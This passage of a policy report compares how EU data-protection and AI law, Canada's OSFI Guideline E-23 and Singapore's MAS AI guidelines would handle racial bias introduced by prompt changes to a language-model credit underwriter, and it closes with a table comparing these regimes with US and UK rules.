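European applicants can already ask for an explanation, without waiting until 2027. EU data protection law entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex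 formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The court added that it might be enough to tell applicants how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is essentially the matched-pair method applied to one person. A lender could rerun an application with a higher income or a smaller loan and report what happened. An applicant's name is personal data too, so if a different name would have turned the denial into an approval, the lender should arguably disclose that. If the model had a suppressed racial signal, the lender would report that the name made no difference, which would be true under the current prompt. A US denial notice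 contains no such comparison. But the lender chooses which facts to vary unless somebody challenges it, and the right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

The ruling also makes hidden states look unpromising as an explanation, because if a formula is too hard for an applicant to follow, 3,840 numbers from layer 24 would be even harder to understand.

EU law on racial discrimination covers indirect discrimination in services available to the public and, as in Britain, applies regardless of intent. Proving a racial gap may be harder than in the United States, because data protection law treats racial origin as a special category of data that lenders can seldom collect. The Omnibus may help a little, since it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A European bank could also avoid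 the need for racial data by testing the model with matched pairs.

### Canada

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks for soundness, published the final text of *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, as Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use* reports. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. The existing version covers only deposit-taking institutions, but the new one will also cover insurers and the branches of foreign banks, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*. The new version does not prohibit any modelling approach.

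OSFI's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so it covers language models. OSFI divides a model into input, processing and result components, much as the withdrawn US guidance did, and describes processing as the part that identifies relationships between inputs. A validator could cite that description to justify examining hidden states, but the description does not require it.

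When OSFI consulted on the draft, institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some throughout the model's life cycle. According to *OSFI Guideline E-23 (2027)*, an unofficial summary on ai-era.pages.dev, a bank using AI should assess the model's transparency, controls for "black box" models, and the risk of bias at the design stage. The model's risk rating then determines how closely the bank reviews it, how often the bank monitors and reassesses it, and who may approve it. A model that denies mortgages should get a high rating. A Canadian bank, like an American one, would probably have to settle in its own policy whether a rewritten prompt counts as a change to the model.

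Canada handles unfairness to customers a little better than the US guidance does. OSFI's definition of model risk starts with adverse financial impact, but its *Backgrounder* says such risks can also affect consumer protection, decision-making and financial stability. A validator could cite this when reporting a racial gap that cost the bank nothing. But E-23 is a guideline, and OSFI's job is to keep institutions safe, so OSFI would most likely treat the memo as evidence about the quality of the bank's controls.

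An applicant would have to rely on human rights law instead. The Canadian Human Rights Act applies to banks and covers discriminatory effects even without proof of intent. Complaints go first to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. A broader federal bill on AI, which would have regulated high-impact systems and biased outputs, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### Singapore

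The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and agents. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS expects firms to meet the two sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027 and the other two by 7 October 2028. The later sections include the controls over a model's life cycle, which matter most for hidden bias.

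Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are not law, and breaking them is not an offence, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. This gives supervisors more leverage than US guidance that expressly rules out criticism for non-compliance. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists managing third-party AI risks as a key expectation and notes that firms may tailor their approach to their risks.

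The draft that MAS published in November 2025 addressed most parts of the problem. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a firm should define what counts as a "fair" outcome and have controls to identify and mitigate harmful bias throughout the life cycle. It should set the level of explainability according to the risk, including how much the final decision relies on AI. It should also have the model independently reviewed before it goes live, monitor it afterwards, and control changes to it. A Singapore bank could address the validators' memo under almost any of these provisions.

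Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* summarises an earlier MAS review, from December 2024, of how banks were testing AI. The methods included sensitivity analysis, tests on sub-populations, stress tests, fairness assessments and simulated attacks. These make up most of the Gemma experiment. A bank could combine them by simulating an attack on the prompt and then measuring fairness again, but the summary presents robustness and fairness as separate kinds of test. Banks also got practical advice in March 2026, when MAS released a toolkit on AI risk and the local banking association published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes both.

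In response to the draft, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, asked MAS to define "protected attributes" for Singapore, explain how firms should handle proxies, and be more concrete about the scope of fairness tests. These requests are reasonable because the draft would be hard to apply without those details. They matter more in Singapore than elsewhere because it has no general statute against racial discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists protected traits for US banks, but a Singapore bank that has to define fairness for itself might decide that equal approval rates are enough.

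ASIFMA also wanted MAS to accept checks on outputs, such as comparing predictions with results, when a model is hard to explain. A supervisor who accepted that would have little use for a steering test. ASIFMA's members also worried about frequent, unannounced changes to third-party products. The draft included testing by the bank to make up for inadequate disclosure by a vendor, and ASIFMA asked what would count as inadequate.

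### Which text comes nearest

| Text | Covers a language model underwriter | Legally binding | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2026 guidance | No | No | April 2026 |
| UK SS1/23 | Yes, at banks with approved internal models | No | May 2024 |
| UK consumer duty | Yes, for retail customers | Yes | July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Yes | December 2027 |
| Canada E-23 | Yes | No | May 2027 |
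| Singapore AI guidelines | Yes | No | October 2027 and October 2028 |

Singapore's approach comes closest to addressing whether a model stays fair when something changes, because the draft applied bias controls across the life cycle and paired them with change management. But it left each bank to decide what is fair, for whom, and how large a gap is tolerable. The EU's rules will have more force, but their duty on bias mostly concerns data and their duty on robustness barely covers fairness. A bank could meet both duties with a fair test set and a model that resists outside attack, and still switch to a prompt that halves approvals for applicants with Black-sounding names.

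The British consumer duty looks the most useful of these instruments for a supervisor who had the memo today, because it is already in force, binds the bank and covers harm that the bank can foresee. The OCC examiner with the same memo could offer only an observation. The FCA would still have to decide how much evidence makes a gap foreseeable, since its rules don't contain a numerical threshold.

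None of the four regimes requires a bank to measure or alter hidden states. The EU comes closest to giving supervisors the means to do so, because they can demand source code, but the Act does not specify whether source code includes a model's parameters. For a model like Gemma, the code alone would reveal almost nothing about race, because everything the model has learned is in its parameters, which are already public.
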